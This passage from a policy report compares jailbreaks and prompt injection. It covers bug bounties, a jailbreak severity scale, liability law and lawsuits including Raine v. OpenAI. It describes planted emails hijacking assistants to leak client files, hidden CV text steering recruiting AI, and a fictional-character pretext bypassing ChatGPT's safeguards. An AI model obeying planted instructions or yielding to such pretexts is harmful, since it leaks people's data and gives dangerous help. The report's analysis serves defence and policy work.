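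Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's reason because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic blocked the technique reported for Fable 5 within weeks, which supports their argument. But AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before launch, which supports Google's. Even if Google is right that the general problem will take years to solve, it can still be wrong to make a known technique so hard to report.

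Researchers admitted to a jailbreak bounty have to keep their findings secret. Anthropic requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers every jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it, unless the company gives permission. OpenAI's biological campaigns have similar terms. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may therefore not be free to warn the competitor. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and was later involved in the Fable 5 dispute, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

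Vendors have a good reason to demand secrecy until they have a fix. Software researchers have long accepted an embargo of a few months, during which they could warn other affected companies privately. Permanent secrecy is harder to defend, because it keeps governments and the public from learning how often the safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which the prompts and harmful answers stay secret, but researchers can describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed.

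Anthropic's cyber channel already comes close to this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other vendors about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because the government's order against Fable 5 put it under pressure. They may be right, but there is also a safety reason for the difference. If a published cyber jailbreak leads attackers to a software flaw, defenders can patch the flaw, but they have no equally quick response to a new pathogen.

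In the longer term, the two want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. CNAS would give the job to government agencies instead. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT centre. It works only if developers choose to respond.

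Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks, so they would benefit if vendors offered better terms. Their account of the SpaceXAI email also depends on their word. But anyone can check most of the exclusions and secrecy terms in the vendors' rules, and those are enough to support the main complaint.

### What a bounty shows about priorities

A bounty shows what a company wants outsiders to look for, which may be very different from where it spends most of its money. The table therefore doesn't establish which risk vendors think matters more, although three large vendors put injection first and Anthropic puts jailbreaks first. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty, but it has run private campaigns on biological jailbreaks and kept Astra's most dangerous functions from the public. Anthropic commissioned the injection tests of Claude Code, even though it offers its $35,000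 for jailbreaks.

The size of a reward also depends on how hard the flaw is to find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Paying $35,000 each for 100 jailbreaks would cost a vendor $3.5 million, and after the first few reports it would mostly be learning that its safeguards were weak. Anthropic can afford to offer that much per jailbreak because few people succeed. So a vendor may exclude jailbreaks because it has too many of them, even if it considers them dangerous.

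The rules are better evidence of what vendors accept responsibility for. OpenAI pays for reports of planted emails that hijack an agent, so it accepts that the attack is a flaw in its product and not a mistake by the person who asked for a summary. By the same test, none of these vendors accepts jailbreaks as flaws to fix. Anthropic comes closest, but it accepts a duty to look for universal jailbreaks in the fields it guards most heavily, not to fix every case where a model gives a forbidden answer.

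### How injection flaws get their scores

Once a vendor has accepted a flaw, customers need to know which flaw it is and how bad it is. A CVE number identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and what they could then read, change or shut down. EchoLeak has a CVE number and a CVSS score of 9.3.

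Microsoft has continued to treat injection in this way. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday (CVE-2026-26129, CVE-2026-26164, CVE-2026-33111)* describes three flaws from May 2026 in how Copilot processes mail, files and chats. Crafted input could make Copilot disclose data that should have stayed with one user or organisation, and Microsoft fixed all three flaws on its own servers. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) explains that the company decides what to pay for such reports using its severity classification for AI systems, the "AI bug bar", alongside the one for its online services.

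CVE numbers and CVSS scores work well for flaws that a vendor can fix in a particular product, but jailbreaks don't normally get either. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, they had no agreed scale for measuring it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Users score each jailbreak on four criteria.

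| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks and targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
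| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | It took months of specialist work, or the finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak could help expert hackers a lot and still be too awkward for most of them to use.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however widely it has spread. Otherwise, Anthropic lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

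Adding the scores may look odd, since the expected-loss example multiplied size by probability. But Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and on a scale like that addition can do the work of multiplication:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

If each point stood for a threefold increase in danger (an invented figure), two points for capability gain would mean 9 times the danger, and two more for breadth would bring the total to 81 times. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and the points come from judgement, not measured losses, so it doesn't follow that a CJS-4 jailbreak will do some fixed multiple of the harm of a CJS-3.

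Anthropic's best worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that let attackers run almost any code on affected systems. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe because the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same jailbreak producing the same finding today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, mentions another of the examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, which rates CJS-4.

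Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. CVSS rates what an attacker could do to a system by exploiting a flaw, and that doesn't change when scanners become able to detect it. The CJS scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, so a jailbreak's rating falls as other tools improve. Because the scales measure different things, comparing a CVSS score of 9.3 for an injection with a CJS-4 for a jailbreak can't show which is worse.

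The rule about capability gain also favors Anthropic. In Anthropic's own tests, the Fable 5 technique that led to the government's order gave attackers almost no added capability, so it would rate at or near the bottom of the scale. The rule is still sensible, but someone other than the vendor should test whether existing tools can do what a jailbreak makes possible.

Because discoverability counts toward severity, a jailbreak scores higher once its finder publishes it, even though the model hasn't changed. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a finder who stays silent may see their work rated as less severe.

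### Criticism and adoption

Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but warns against relying on them alone, as many organisations did for years with CVSS scores. Those organisations chose which flaws to fix first without checking whether criminals were exploiting them or whether the affected system mattered. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that considers such factors. The CJS scale likewise leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach, although the same technique is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

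That omission matters most when a jailbreak arrives inside an injection, because the victim's access determines the damage. It matters less when the attacker is the user, who can connect the model to any tools they like.

Critics also object that the companies writing the scale are the ones whose models it scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but point out that a developer looks better if it rates a jailbreak as minor. They want independent experts to hear appeals, and they want equivalent scales for other dangerous fields. Resilient Cyber would rather build on OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers more than jailbreaks, though Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a jailbreak scale modelled on CVSS that Mozilla's bounty programme had already made. If every organisation keeps its own scale, a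 "high" rating from one may mean little to another.

Developers have made some progress towards a shared standard for rating jailbreaks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which matches the name of the top CJS level. *Explained* (Kumari) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the framework rates jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Its backing by those members gives it a better chance than Anthropic's draft of becoming the shared standard, but the developers still control it, and it too covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for biological jailbreaks,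 which it assesses with an internal rubric, deciding at its sole discretion what counts.

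## What falls to the deployer in guidance, contracts and law

Only the vendor can retrain a rented language model, but the company that deploys it decides which mailboxes it can read, which tools it can use and whether a person has to approve each payment. A deployer can therefore do a lot to limit the damage from an injection, but it can do nothing about a jailbreak by someone who uses the same model through their own account with the vendor.

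Official guidance and vendors' contracts mostly follow this division, but the law follows it less closely. Courts have decided very little about either attack.

### Planning for an attack that works

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection.

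He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". An organisation should therefore assume that an attacker who fools the model can do whatever the model's tools allow. If it can't accept the risk that remains once those tools are limited, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

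To decide what to allow, he recommends a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The accountant wouldn't let a stranger open her client files, so her assistant shouldn't be able to open them while reading a stranger's email. It could still summarise the email, but it couldn't answer a prospective client by looking up how the firm had handled a similar case, which is the sort of help people buy these assistants for.

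The same rule would protect a shop if a customer talked its chatbot into promising half price, because customers can't set prices. It doesn't help against a jailbreak for dangerous knowledge, because that knowledge is in the model itself and there is no application privilege to remove.

David C prefers limits in ordinary code to filters that look for suspicious text, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" injection. He also wants organisations to log what the model reads and does, because failed tool calls may reveal someone who is still refining an attack. Those failures won't appear in the organisation's logs if the attacker has already practised on their own copy of the assistant.

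His history of SQL injection suggests that deployers shouldn't carry the whole burden. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. They became rare after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults and methods. He fears a similar wave of breaches from AI applications. Websites had to adopt the better methods themselves, but a safe default protects even a company that has never heard of the attack. The vendor sets the defaults for a finished AI product.

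### How Microsoft divides the work

Microsoft's "shared responsibility model" for its AI services separates the model and its hosting from the application built around it, and both from the way people use that application. The customer's share depends on how much of the system it builds. The table simplifies the division given in a Microsoft e-book.

| What the customer buys | Who secures the model | Who secures the application | Who secures its use |
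|---|---|---|---|
| A finished product, such as Copilot | Microsoft | Microsoft | Customer |
| Access to a hosted model, for the customer's own application | Microsoft | Customer | Customer |
| Computing power, for the customer's own model | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Microsoft assigns the filtering of jailbreaks and other harmful inputs to the model level. It expects whoever secures the application to inspect plugins, data connections and any outside content that goes into a prompt. A customer that builds its own assistant on a hosted model is therefore responsible for much of the work of preventing injections, while Microsoft remains responsible for most of the work of preventing jailbreaks. EchoLeak affected a finished Microsoft product, so under this division Microsoft was responsible for fixing it, and it did so.

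Responsibility is less clear when a customer adds to a finished product. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* treats the choice of data sources, connectors and plugins as part of the application. If the accountant's firm connects Copilot to an extra store of client files, it has changed a layer that Microsoft otherwise secures, and each side could reasonably blame the other for a leak.

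Microsoft also wants more emphasis on "user behavior and accountability", because users have much influence over what a model produces. That makes sense for an employee who jailbreaks the company's chatbot, but it makes much less sense for the accountant.

Microsoft has a separate responsibility model for agents. The safety documentation for the Microsoft Agent Framework, its toolkit for building them, makes application developers ultimately responsible for secure data flows, according to Liberty's summary in *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development*. Developers are expected to validate inputs and configure tools appropriately. They can restrict a tool, but validating an input usually means checking it against a rule, such as whether a date is a real date, and no such rule reliably separates a legitimate email from one with a planted command. On David C's argument, it is therefore impossible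 to complete part of the job that the documentation gives developers.

### What the terms of service pass on

Under OpenAI's terms, users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A user who jailbreaks ChatGPT breaks a contract, which gives OpenAI a reason to close the account and an argument if the user later sues. The term doesn't bind a hospital that the user attacks, because the hospital never agreed to it.

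With injection, the person who plants the text may have no account with the vendor and so no contract to break. The victim does have a contract, but it usually limits what they can recover. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, so someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $240. The same terms required businesses to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over the businesses' use of the service.

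Large customers can negotiate better terms, and courts don't always enforce such caps. Still, a small firm that accepts the standard contract takes on nearly all the financial risk of an attack it can only partly prevent.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between companies that develop AI and organisations that use it. Three of its articles matter most here.

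| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model itself from theft or tampering | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 |
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system suitably accurate and robust, and resistant to outsiders who try to alter its use, output or performance | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
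| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and report it if it becomes dangerous | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

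Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk, is the article most relevant to jailbreaks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and the leading models exceed that threshold. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Under the code, they must assess risks that include a model helping with biological and chemical weapons or with hacking, and they should have safeguards that withstand jailbreaking.

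Article 15 comes close to describing injection, in which an outsider plants text to alter a system's output, but it covers only high-risk systems. David C's example of an injection is a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so the provider will have to guard against such injections, and the employer will have to oversee the system and keep its logs. An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk, even though hijacking one could do more damage than getting a candidate an undeserved interview.

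A deployer can also become a provider. If the accountant's firm starts using its general assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant now has a high-risk purpose, and the firm takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. Few small firms are likely to realise this.

### When a hijacked agent leaks personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the accountant's firm whatever category its assistant falls into. The firm is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its clients' data. The vendor is usually a "processor", which handles the data on the firm's behalf. Both must take security measures appropriate to the risk.

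If the assistant forwards client files to a stranger, the firm has had a personal data breach. Once the firm becomes aware of the breach, it must report it to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the clients is high, the firm must tell them too. A vendor that discovers the breach first must tell the firm without undue delay.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had leaked millions of people's data. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the data controller has to prove it was appropriate. It also held that a person's fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage. A firm whose assistant leaked client files through an injection would therefore have to justify the access it gave the assistant, and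 clients could claim compensation even if nobody had yet used their files.

### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of its rules would help the victim of an injection. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, and the manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Vendors would struggle to use that defence for either attack, because they know that their models are vulnerable, even if they can't fully fix them.

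But the directive covers only some kinds of damage to individuals, including death, injury, harm to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. If a hijacked assistant deletes a person's family photographs, that person may have a claim. The accountant's firm has no claim because it is a company and uses the files for work. Her clients probably don't have one either, since a leak copies their data without destroying it.

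Jailbreaks raise different difficulties. Courts will judge whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's preamble extends to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are a distracted machine operator and a child, and neither is much like a criminal who spends days breaking a model's safeguards. The preamble also excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so a vendor could argue that a harmful answer is only information.

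The European Commission proposed a companion law to make it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault, but abandoned it in 2025. Victims whose losses fall outside the directive have to rely on their contracts, privacy law or national rules on negligence.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known ruling on a deployer's chatbot, concerned wrong information given to a customer, not an attack. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

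Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

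The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A company that provides a chatbot to its customers can't treat the chatbot as a separate person when it makes a mistake. The same reasoning would probably apply if text planted on a web page had caused the wrong answer, at least if the airline could reasonably have prevented it.

The Moffatt ruling wouldn't help the customer who tricked the shop's chatbot into promising half price. Moffatt won because he reasonably relied on what he had read, and someone who has just typed instructions to override the shop's rules can't plausibly claim to have believed the offer.

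### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

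OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. According to PC Gamer, it attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got past its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a character. It relied on its user agreement, which, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, prohibits use by teenagers without a parent's permission, bypassing protective measures, and use for suicide or self-harm. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused the company of trying to shift the blame onto the teenager.

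If OpenAI's account is right, Raine used a simple jailbreak, a pretext. That would not by itself clear OpenAI of responsibility. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists foreseeable misuse among the issues early AI cases are testing. People have used fictional characters to get around ChatGPT's rules since its first months, so it is hard to call that trick unforeseeable. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it said that it foresaw the problem and built reasonable protections against it.

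The parents dispute that too. They allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard that would have ended such conversations automatically, and that it did not act when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged their son's messages. If they can prove this, the case will depend much less on what he told the chatbot.

No court has yet decided whether the misuse defence works. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine is among the cases named in the order (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). In July lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation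 to last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still called whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible an open question.

US courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, a judge let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the death of another teenager. George Mason University (2026) lists as one point of the case that a chatbot may count as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes courts that avoid the general question and ask whether a particular feature, such as a warning or a safeguard, works like the parts of an ordinary product.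 That approach suits jailbreak cases, where the argument is about how one safeguard failed. It also means a vendor may have to hand over its internal test results long before trial, even if it eventually wins.

### A hijacked email assistant

Suppose the accountant works for a small firm in Ireland, which bought her AI assistant as a finished product. A stranger's email causes the assistant to send 300 clients' tax records to an outside address.

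The vendor and the firm could each have prevented this, but the accountant couldn't. The vendor could have closed the route the data left by, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. The firm could have kept client files away from an assistant that reads email from strangers, or required a person to approve messages to new addresses.

The firm faces the consequences first. It has to notify the regulator, warn its clients, answer their claims for compensation and prove that its security was appropriate. The NCSC's advice isn't binding, least of all in Ireland, but a client's lawyer could use it to show that the danger was public knowledge by December 2025. A firm that gave the assistant access to every file and let it send mail without restriction would struggle to defend that choice.

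Whether the firm can recover any of the money from the vendor is much less certain. The contract probably caps its claim. Under the GDPR, a processor is liable if it fails in its own duties, including security, or acts against the controller's instructions. The firm could argue that the vendor's software went against its instructions by following an attacker's. The vendor would reply that the model runs under the firm's account with permissions the firm chose, and that no vendor can make a model immune to injection. Both arguments are plausible, and a court would have to decide whether "appropriate" security means the best protection available for a model or sometimes requires not connecting the model to the files at all.

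The vendor's position would be even better if the firm had built the assistant itself on a rented model, because under Microsoft's division of the work, the firm would then have been responsible for securing the application.

### A jailbroken model

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a frontier model and uses it to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The attack delays a patient's treatment, and she is permanently injured.

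This case has no deployer whose settings could have limited the damage. The vendor could have used stronger classifiers, noticed the account sooner or kept the ability from the public, and the hospital could perhaps have patched its systems. The criminal owes everyone compensation, but the police may never find the criminal, so the hospital bears the cost of recovery. It also has to report the breach of its patients' data. If the vendor neglected its duties under Article 55, the Commission can fine it, but the money doesn't go to the patients.

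She could sue the vendor, which would probably answer that it owed her no duty. OpenAI is already making that argument in cases about mass shootings. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Relatives, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia say it should have warned the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs claim two employees had judged the threat credible, while OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for reporting it.

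In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, that it had no duty to alert the police, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. On 17 December the judge is due to hear OpenAI's earlier request to move the case to British Columbia.

OpenAI has taken a similar position in Florida, where victims' families and survivors are suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss them again (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

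Neither set of cases depends on a jailbreak, but a jailbreak could help either side. If the criminal had to defeat a vendor's safeguards, that vendor looks more careful than one whose model complied without a jailbreak. But if a researcher had reported the same jailbreak months earlier and received only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper says happened to him, the patient's lawyers could argue that the vendor knew about the danger and ignored it.

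They would also have to prove that the jailbreak made a difference, since the vendor could argue that the criminal would have done the same damage with an open-weight model. They would have far less evidence on that question than researchers have in a controlled trial.
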